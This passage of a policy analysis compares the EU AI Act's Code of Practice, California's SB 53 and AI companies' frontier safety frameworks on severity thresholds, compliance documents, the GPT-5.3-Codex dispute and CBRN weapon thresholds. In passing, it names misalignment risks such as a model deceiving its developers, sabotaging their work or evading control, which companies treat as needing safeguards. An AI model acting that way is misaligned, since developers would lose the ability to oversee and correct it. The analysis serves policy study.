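The drafters seem to be right about the wording. Article 3(65) lists reach as one way for a risk to have a significant impact, but it separately requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot remove that requirement. CDT has a better reply for those who accept this strict reading. It cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against people who use it. The research concerns one dialect and the effect of model size, so it does not establish that discrimination in general worsens in frontier models. But it suggests that the drafters were too quick to treat bias as unrelated to capability.

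CDT's most persuasive argument is that the other laws leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems (the finished products), and many products built on a powerful model fall outside the regulated classes. Even the maker of a regulated product can do little about a bias in somebody else's model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. The General Data Protection Regulation covers some models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

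The final Code gave the critics part of what they wanted. The third draft offered its longer list for "potential consideration", while the final text requires signatories to draw on the examples when they compile their candidate risks, and adds concentration of power and public mental health to those examples. But the drafters kept the link to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of systemic risk, so a signatory must now consider discrimination but may still conclude that it is not systemic. The experts responsible for the chapter went further in their statement on the final text, urging the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier capabilities.

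### Guidance in 2026

In a note in the Code's second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list might belong in the Office's guidelines rather than in the Code, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every developer, including those that do not sign. The law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists five sets of Commission guidelines on the Act up to July 2026, one of them a draft. None has a title that refers to types of systemic risk. The most relevant set, from July 2025, covers the scope of the duties on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

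The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, shows that the Act also kept its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The drafters had warned that many models would soon pass this threshold. More developers may therefore have to assess the four specified risks for models that are no longer among the most advanced.

On 25 June, the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, issued a warning about systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models. The warning bears directly on cyber offence, one of the Code's specified risks. The board has no power over the Code, and it uses "systemic" to refer to the financial system. But signatories must gather outside information relevant to each risk they assess, so a company would struggle to explain to the AI Office why it ignored this warning when assessing cyber offence.

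The experts who drafted the chapter recommended a review every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. On that schedule, the first regular review of the four specified risks would be due in mid-2027.

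## How companies fitted their own severity levels to the legal ones

Unlike the EU's definition of systemic risk, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes fixed amounts of harm. A company subject to both laws has to decide how bad an outcome must be before its safety process applies. The large developers had mostly decided this before either law took effect. OpenAI had chosen figures far above California's, while Google had used the word "severe" rather than a figure.

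### OpenAI's threshold and California's

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53's thresholds are 50 people and $1 billion. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's thresholds are at least 40 times California's for people and 200 times for damage. On a looser reading of 1,000 people and $100 billion, they are still 20 and 100 times as high.

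SB 53 sets lower thresholds than OpenAI's policy for both financial harm and harm to people, but the gap is much wider for financial harm. This is because one victim corresponds to $20 million under California's figures, compared with about $100 million under OpenAI's.

The ratio between OpenAI's and California's dollar thresholds also compares different kinds of loss. If a cyberattack stopped card payments across the United States for several weeks, lost sales and wages might run to hundreds of billions of dollars, all of which would be economic damage in OpenAI's sense. California counts only damage to or loss of property, and a developer would argue that lost sales are not property. An incident could therefore conceivably pass OpenAI's much higher threshold and miss California's.

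OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover many lesser harms. Severity is one of five tests a risk must pass before OpenAI makes it a Tracked Category, which has thresholds and safeguards attached. There must also be a plausible causal path to the harm and a way to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in that form with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. SB 53's exclusion for public information roughly corresponds to the net-new test, but the law has no test of measurability, so a foreseeable and material risk counts in California even if nobody knows how to test for it.

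The gap in numbers matters less when OpenAI already has a category for the danger. For example, a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent and so enable an attack that kills 300 people in a crowded hall. That is six times California's figure but far below OpenAI's "thousands". The model would still trigger safeguards, because OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry covers helping a novice create known threats, regardless of the number of victims.

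An unsupervised model could impersonate a bank's executives and persuade staff to send it $3 billion. SB 53 covers this risk because theft is listed conduct and the loss is three times the threshold. Under OpenAI's voluntary policy, a $3 billion loss is far below severe harm, and none of the policy's three Tracked Categories concerns fraud. A company that chose what to assess using only its old severity level could therefore miss risks that California expects it to consider.

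### Thresholds without numbers

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) describes two grades of harm but doesn't set a numerical threshold for either. Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without added protections could pose a heightened risk of "severe" harm. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels below these, for harm that is "significant" but not severe.

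The choice of adjective affects what Google must do. Before Google releases a model that has reached either kind of level, it must judge the remaining risk acceptable. At a Critical level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the severe risk far enough. In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) welcomes the earlier warning but criticises Google for not explaining the difference. The researcher notes that for CBRN weapons, the two levels are nearly identical apart from the adjective.

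Because of this vagueness, readers can't tell whether an incident with 60 deaths would be "significant" or "severe". If "severe" starts at about the level OpenAI chose, most of the range between California's threshold and OpenAI's would be "significant". Google has Tracked levels only for CBRN and for a model's stealth and situational awareness, so a cyberattack that killed 60 people might then fall below its only cyber threshold, even though SB 53 could count it as catastrophic. Google may well intend "severe" to include such an attack, but outsiders can't confirm that from the text.

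Anthropic's voluntary policy ties safeguards to what a model can do. It lists thresholds for producing chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and for automating research in key fields. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, the policy also recommends that every developer, at certain thresholds, give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. That standard concerns how much a model changes the odds of a catastrophe, which SB 53's casualty figure does not address. Anthropic revises the policy often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a November paper on AI safety, cites version 3.4 from July.

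In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which concerns capabilities that could lead to "severe, large-scale outcomes". Meta has since renamed the document again, and *The Conscience Fallacy* cites an October version as the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework 2.1.

xAI avoided the problem of matching thresholds by pointing to the statute. In xAI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published the day before SB 53 took effect, the company wrote that the risks it covers include, "but is not limited to", catastrophic risk as the act defines it. A reference of this kind brings in the injuries, the listed conduct and the exclusions without any danger of copying them wrongly. It also gives the reader no idea how far beyond the statute xAI goes. The successor, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June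 and describes its subject as "significant risks".

| Document | Date | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force January 2026 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| The Code | July 2025 | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
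| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 2026 | "Severe" harm at Critical levels; "significant" harm at Tracked levels |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 | April 2026 | Catastrophic harm, with safeguards tied to capabilities |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | April 2026 | "Severe, large-scale outcomes" |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework | December 2025 | Significant risks, including SB 53's catastrophic risk |

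*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common scale for misuse risks based on expected harm, the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. The method divides a risk into representative scenarios, separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds, and uses indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate how much a given model adds. Google's misuse thresholds already use similar language, referring to "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

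Ranking risks by expected harm would give very different results from SB 53 in some cases. Suppose a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people. The expected harm is five deaths a year, and California would count the risk if a chance of that size is "material". If the ten chemical attacks from the earlier example, with 40 deaths in each, were certain to happen, the expected harm would be 400 deaths, 80 times as much, but California's single-incident condition would exclude them. The advantage of California's approach is that a company needs only a rough estimate of the probability, which may be all that anyone can give for attacks that have never happened.

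### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes. It is OpenAI's complete framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller framework that the company maintains under the EU's Code. OpenAI uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also mixes the two laws. It includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, such as single incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in lost or damaged property. Both thresholds and much of the wording come from SB 53. OpenAI sorts the risks into the Code's four categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

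OpenAI mentions only fatalities, however, so the earlier example of a chemical leak with 60 serious injuries and no deaths passes California's threshold but does not meet OpenAI's figure. OpenAI introduces that figure with "including", which makes more than 50 fatalities an example of severe harm rather than its lower limit, so 60 serious injuries can count too. If OpenAI had written "means" instead, its definition would have excluded the leak and left out part of what SB 53 covers. OpenAI also states that "systemic" covers catastrophic risks under the act, which supports the same reading.

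The drawback is that an outsider now can't find a lower limit for "severe harm" in the document. The Preparedness Framework's definition can't be used to set one, because OpenAI plainly means to include 51 deaths, which is far short of that definition's "thousands." OpenAI also warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. An employee who took the printed figure literally might overlook a chemical release that maims far more people than it kills. Adding "or serious injuries" would have made it clear that injuries count too.

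In another respect, OpenAI's definition is wider than California's. It does not repeat the conduct listed in SB 53, so it literally covers any incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths. That would include fatal errors by hospital dosing software, which SB 53 excludes. But such errors belong to none of the four categories that the definition "currently addresses", and OpenAI has tiers only for those categories, so its testing does not cover them. OpenAI's category descriptions do include some of California's listed conduct. They place crimes committed by a model, and its evasion of control, under loss of control.

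California's lower casualty figure also seems to have changed little about when OpenAI's safeguards apply. For biological and chemical weapons, the second and third tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and the cyber tiers are close to the framework's cyber thresholds. The new first tier describes much weaker models. OpenAI's legal document therefore uses a casualty figure about 40 times lower, but OpenAI still expects serious danger at the same level of ability. This may be reasonable, since a novice who can make a known weapon might kill 60 people or 6,000. But it makes the tiers a better guide than the casualty figure to what OpenAI will tolerate.

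OpenAI's treatment of internal models is less satisfactory. It applies its assessment process to released models, and "in some cases" to internal ones for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and gives circumvention of oversight as only one example. OpenAI's process therefore omits other risks from internal use, such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan an attack. Its security programme partly covers this risk by screening staff and monitoring for insider threats.

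### One document or two

Anthropic had separated its legal compliance document from its voluntary policy five months before OpenAI did. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major AI company had yet detailed its plans for SB 53. Anthropic wrote that the framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control, and that it includes a tiered system for evaluating models against these risks. By July 2026 Anthropic was also listing harmful manipulation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

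Anthropic's two documents soon covered different risks. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, from February 2026, removed nuclear and radiological risks and all references to cyber operations. Anthropic gave no reason. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. If so, Anthropic can act on that judgement of severity in a voluntary policy but not under the Code, which requires signatories to assess CBRN and cyber offence however unlikely a disaster seems.

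Google kept a single framework. The framework names neither SB 53 nor the Code, apart from a footnote link to Anthropic's announcement, but much of its language comes from the EU. For example, Google identifies risks by considering its models' "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", the Code's three headings for sources of risk. Readers who don't know the Code can't see what Google is responding to, or tell which steps a law requires and which ones Google chose.

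To get around that difficulty, METR wrote a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), in the voice of an imaginary developer. The template labels each passage by origin. Two labels mark text derived from different parts of the Code or the AI Act, one marks text derived from SB 53, and another marks everything else, such as example methods and best practices. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code. In November METR added SB 53 to the same document, with a new section on reports about internal use. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either law, and says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

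The main argument for separate documents is that SB 53 requires a large developer to follow what it publishes. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's new voluntary policy includes a roadmap of safety goals that the company calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". A company lawyer would hesitate to put such goals in a document that carries a penalty of up to $1 million for each breach, so a company with only one document might publish fewer of them.

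OpenAI gives the further reason that it intends the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risk. The document may therefore use its own definitions, and it does not depend on the laws' computing thresholds, so a small but dangerous model could come under the Preparedness Framework but not the legal one.

The drawback is that a company's most demanding promises can be ones that no regulator can enforce. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the law would formalise existing practices, citing its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and hold companies to the commitments in their frameworks. In December 2025 it added that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning such commitments. Two months later it dropped the policy's implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic did so openly and explained its reasons at length,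 but SB 53 did not require it to. The law makes developers publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks, and Anthropic treated the policy as a voluntary document separate from its framework under the law.

GovAI researchers have argued that the separation was unnecessary. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which gives its author's views and not the institute's, refers to that argument and "tentatively" welcomes Google's decision not to follow Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers seem to be right that neither law requires two documents, and METR's template supports this view. The worry about discouraging ambitious goals is harder to dismiss. A company with a single document could address it by adding to METR's labels a statement of which passages it presents as its legal commitments, though California's Attorney General might dispute where the company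 drew the line.

A single document can also contain loose promises. Google's security levels are recommendations, and Google can depart from them if it "otherwise" judges its security adequate. It can also treat a risk as smaller because a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker protections. These provisions may be sensible, but they would make a breach hard to prove.

### What the choice makes binding

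SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the company but requires it to comply with what it writes, so what matters in court is whether the company broke its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gives some idea of how much there was to enforce just before the act took effect. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%.

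For OpenAI and Anthropic, the designated compliance framework is the obvious source of binding commitments, but it may not be the only one. The act defines a frontier AI framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework arguably fits that definition. OpenAI also writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The Attorney General could argue that both are binding. OpenAI would answer that it clearly identified only one as its framework under the act, and a court would probably give that considerable weight.

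A voluntary policy still has some legal significance, because the act's ban on misleading safety statements applies wherever a developer makes them. A company could break the ban by claiming in its policy to have safeguards that did not exist, but probably not by promising a safeguard in good faith and later changing its mind.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, before it had published its separate legal framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was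 confident it had complied.

The disagreement concerns one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. When a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protections against misuse for external deployment. For large-scale internal deployment, it also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which protect against the model itself, for instance deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project said these safeguards appeared to be missing. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to act independently over long periods. It had given this reading in the safety report released with the model, and it judged that the model lacked that autonomy.

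The text supports the critics' reading. In the row, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that describes the risk, and the column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI could argue that the safeguards are meant for the risk described beside them and serve no purpose where that risk is absent, which is a plausible account of why it wrote the rule. But if a company can narrow a rule in this way in the same week it releases the model, the rule does little to constrain it.

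The requirement applies to large-scale internal deployment, so releasing the model to customers would not have triggered it. This helps OpenAI, because the Attorney General would have to establish how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model.

OpenAI's reading still requires someone to decide whether the model is autonomous. Nolan reports that OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already had the top scores on public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had thus made a safeguard depend on an ability it could not reliably measure, and it released the model despite that uncertainty. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a more cautious practice, in which OpenAI has treated models as having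 crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

Under SB 53, failing to follow the published framework is enough for a penalty. The Attorney General would not need to show that the model had killed anyone or destroyed any property, and nobody alleged that it had. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little of companies, which choose their own plans, may change them, and must follow them and describe them honestly.

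The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty, lawsuit or ruling over the release appears to have become public since. *The Conscience Fallacy* still cited the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework in November 2026, so OpenAI seems not to have changed the disputed wording.

The legal position has nevertheless changed, because OpenAI has since designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. That document has a similar tier for cyber capability but attaches no misalignment safeguards to it. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself decides what is appropriate and acceptable. If it released a similar model today, the Midas Project could cite the same row of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI could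 answer that the row is voluntary.

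## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Companies and legislators agree more about CBRN weapons than about any other risk. But the two laws describe different kinds of help from AI, and companies publish far more about biological weapons than about the other three types.

### Expert help and lower barriers

SB 53 covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. The Code covers the risk that a model enables CBRN attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. Unlike California's wording, which concerns the quality of the help, the Code's concerns how much difference it makes.

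A model might give a government weapons programme excellent advice that its fifty specialists already know. The advice is expert-level, so it is among the conduct California lists, but the developer could argue that it did not materially contribute to any harm. Under the EU Code, the advice has neither lowered the programme's barriers to making weapons nor made those weapons more harmful. A person with little training might instead get thousands of correct but ordinary answers. The Code covers this if the answers significantly lower the barriers for that person, but California's wording leaves it unclear whether they count as expert-level assistance.

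The Code also includes accidents. Suppose a vaccine laboratory uses a model to modify a virus, the virus escapes, and 2,000 people die. SB 53 does not define "weapon", but a virus made for vaccine research isn't one in the ordinary sense. The deaths would probably fall outside California's definition even though they are 40 times its threshold.

The Code covers the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of weapons or materials, whereas SB 53 mentions only creation and release. If a model helped a group steal a finished weapon, that would count as acquisition under the Code, but under SB 53 California's Attorney General would have to argue that the theft was part of the release.

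OpenAI's compliance framework copies the Code's description of this category almost word for word, including the references to accidents and materials. But OpenAI's tiers describe people or models producing threats, so they don't measure whether a model makes accidents more likely.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's compliance framework has three tiers for CBRN risk, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has two levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 when it reports test results.

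| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Mainly experts | Little or no advantage | Public information and search engines |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full production of a regulated or new biological one | None given |
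| Google, Tracked Level | Actors with low to medium resources | A material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe" harm | A world without generative AI |
| Google, Critical Level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None given |
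| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | New weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI distinguishes its first two tiers by who can use the answer. Tier 1 covers help that barely improves on a search engine or gives experts a small advantage, even when it includes step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. A model reaches Tier 2 when its help to a novice resembles a conversation with a specialist and lets the novice succeed.

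One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Tier 3 is to complete the whole process of making a weapon without people. OpenAI mentions only biological threats in this criterion, so a model that could do the same for a known chemical weapon would not reach Tier 3 this way.

OpenAI sorts users by skill, while Google sorts them by resources. A specialist with no money and a rich amateur could both count as "low to medium resourced" under Google's wording, but a large state programme could not. Google's two levels differ more than the GovAI researcher's comment about the adjectives suggests. The Critical Level refers to "expected harm", which combines probability with size, and the Tracked Level refers to a "material risk" of attacks. Google does not explain whether a very small chance of an enormous attack would meet the Critical Level.

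For the Critical Level, Google also recommends security protections against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, because defences against some CBRN threats are so hard to build that a leak of the model could be highly damaging. It recommends no particular security standard for the Tracked Level.

Anthropic and California define "catastrophic" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing their thresholds. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and leaves SB 53's definition to separate documents. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the September version of its most capable model, applies the same CB-1 wording under both the voluntary policy and the compliance framework. A model too weak to help cause harm on the scale the voluntary policy describes might still help someone carry out a chemical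 attack that kills 60 people. SB 53 covers such an attack, but it is unclear whether CB-1 does.

### Anthropic's change to its higher threshold

Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to produce weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new text lowers the required damage to roughly the level of COVID-19, but requires that the model be able to replace scarce experts, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates would not need one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

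In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and judged that it did not cross the revised threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and wrote that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. That finding nearly meets the first half of the old test. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold depends on whether the help extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19.

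The practical effect was probably small, because Anthropic restricted access to the model's advanced biology abilities anyway. It kept the same restrictions for Mythos 5.1, which it also placed below CB-2 on the grounds that the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch. An outside assessment of that decision, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to run more tests with human participants.

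Anthropic also recommends more for the industry than it commits to doing itself. At CB-2, it thinks developers would probably need security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal a model. For its own part, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats.

### Why the baseline matters

A fixed baseline keeps small improvements from adding up unnoticed. If a company compared each model only with the previous one, each release might add a little help without crossing a threshold, even if the total increase over five years was enormous. OpenAI avoids this by comparing Tier 2 models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Anthropic's 2023 baseline is more lenient to the developer, because help that models could already give that year doesn't count as added.

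Google's baseline, as written, is the strictest of the three because it excludes generative AI. But Google can discount a risk that competitors' models already pose, so it could still release a model that reaches the Critical Level by helping attackers far more than a search engine would.

### Does help for a novice count as "expert-level"?

A model might help someone with a basic science degree reach ordinary competence, which is enough to make a known weapon. OpenAI's Tier 2 and Anthropic's CB-1 describe almost exactly this case. Such help also lowers barriers in the Code's sense. Whether it meets California's definition depends on what "expert-level" refers to.

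The grammar favours reading "expert-level" as a description of the assistance, though a developer could argue that it describes the result, so that help counts only if it gives the user an expert's ability. A professor who guides a student through a difficult procedure gives expert-level assistance, even if the student ends up merely competent. OpenAI's examples also support the first reading, since it describes the information that a Tier 2 model gives novices as "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts".

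A model that works more like a good teaching assistant is a harder case, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the difference is real. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 3 means "expert-level" guidance, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The biology experts gave a median score of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts put the model at the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

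As a precaution, Anthropic nevertheless treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1. So a company can judge that a model may help novices make biological weapons even when most of its biology experts rate the help below "expert-level". If a court borrowed Anthropic's scale, some help that triggers safeguards under CB-1 would not be listed conduct in California. The evidence for this gap is thin, because there were only a few raters, the chemists disagreed almost completely, and advice that only saves a specialist time could help a beginner far more.

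Other results suggest the opposite. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, while human experts averaged 0.221. In an exercise about defending crops against an engineered disease, teams of general biologists using the model did nearly as well as teams with specialists in plant disease. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise involved people with PhDs doing protective work, so it provides little evidence of what a novice could achieve with a weapon.

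Novices are also worse at noticing the model's errors. Anthropic reports that the model made overoptimistic plans and sometimes guessed quantities, and that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these mistakes. A model can therefore give advice that impresses experts without enabling a beginner to succeed. Under SB 53, the quality of the advice determines whether it is listed conduct, while the user's chance of success affects whether the risk of mass casualties is foreseeable and material.

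Helping a novice probably counts as expert-level assistance under California's definition in most cases that could plausibly kill more than 50 people. Textbook answers are not usually enough for a novice to cause harm on that scale, and a model that supplies what is missing is providing judgement that would otherwise come from an expert. A developer that adopts safeguards at the novice threshold does not need to decide whether such help counts. The uncertainty would matter more to a developer that wanted to leave novice help out of its published assessments.

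### Public facts and new combinations

Much of a model's information about weapons comes from published research, so SB 53's exclusion for public information could in principle remove a large part of this category. How much it removes depends on the form of the model's answer. The exclusion probably does not cover a working procedure that a model assembles from scattered papers, even if every fact in it is public.

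If the model only lists the papers and summarises each one, its developer can argue convincingly that the answer resembles an ordinary literature review. OpenAI treats simple collection similarly, placing a model that "aggregates publicly available information within distinct domains" in Tier 1. The phrase "within distinct domains" suggests that combining facts from different fields could be more serious.

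The exclusion protects a developer least when its model helps with troubleshooting, which is likely where the model is most useful to a beginner. When a novice describes a failed attempt and asks what went wrong, no public source contains an answer in similar form, because nobody else has made that exact attempt. OpenAI treats accurate and successful troubleshooting as a sign of Tier 2.

The exclusion can also grow over time, unlike OpenAI's baseline, which is fixed at the tools available in 2021. Suppose one developer's model writes a complete plan, a user posts it on a public website, and a second developer's model later gives the same plan. The second developer could argue that the website is a source "other than a foundation model". The Attorney General would reply that a foundation model wrote the text, and that the Legislature did not intend to let AI companies excuse one another. The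 act does not settle the point. If the developer won, the risk from that plan would fall outside California's definition, but the model would still exceed OpenAI's baseline and could still reach Tier 2.

The Code has no such exclusion, though a signatory can take public sources into account when it estimates how much a model lowers the barriers.

### The missing half of the category

The four letters of "CBRN" suggest equal treatment, but companies' thresholds and published tests mostly concern the first two.

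| Document | Chemical and biological weapons | Radiological and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the Code | Named | Named |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Tracked, with thresholds | For further research |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Named, with specific thresholds | Named, with no specific thresholds |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Covered by the general CBRN levels | Covered by the general CBRN levels |
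| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Two thresholds | No threshold |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Named | Named |

In February 2026, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its voluntary policy. Before then, the policy had a CBRN threshold, added in March 2025, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. This was arguably the most relevant threshold for nuclear weapons, which only states have built so far.

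OpenAI says it has done less on nuclear weapons because much of the necessary information is classified, and because a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which are very hard to get. It concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside of a classified context", and promises to keep researching the threat and consult national security officials.

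This is a reasonable account of nuclear weapons, but OpenAI also applies it to radiological weapons, where it is much weaker. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It needs neither fissile material nor a secret bomb design, and hospitals and industry use radioactive sources. Such a weapon might kill few people but make part of a city unusable, so it could pass California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage without passing the one for casualties. OpenAI gives no reason why a company could not study that scenario.

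The two laws give different weight to the physical obstacles. Under SB 53, a developer could argue that no private group is likely to obtain fissile material, so its model poses no material risk of contributing to a nuclear attack. The Code does not allow a signatory to drop the risk at that stage. However, the Code treats CBRN as a single risk, so a company could argue that tiers for biology and chemistry alone meet the requirement for measurable tiers.

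Recent system cards, the safety reports that companies release with their models, contain little on radiological and nuclear weapons. The card for Mythos 5.1 has a chapter on chemical and biological tests but no section on the other two. The technology news site Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a "High" rating for biological and chemical risk, a category that by definition excludes radiological and nuclear risk.

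Even chemical weapons get less attention than biological ones. All the automated weapons-related tests in the Mythos 5.1 card concern biology, and the assessment of chemical risk depends on human testers' judgement. For Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released earlier in 2026, Anthropic ran only automated tests because the model was less capable than others it had already assessed, so it did no dedicated chemical weapons testing. It did monitor for chemical misuse and block the most dangerous requests.

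A model may have been tested for nuclear risks even if no results have been published. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret setting in April 2024. The results of such tests may be impossible to publish. SB 53 allows developers to redact documents to protect national security, but a developer could still state that a test took place and that its results are classified.

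Anthropic and the NNSA later built a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says that nuclear risks are hard for a private company to evaluate alone. A classifier partly avoids that problem because it can flag dangerous requests even if no one has established how much the model could help. However, it does not measure the model's capability, which a threshold depends on.

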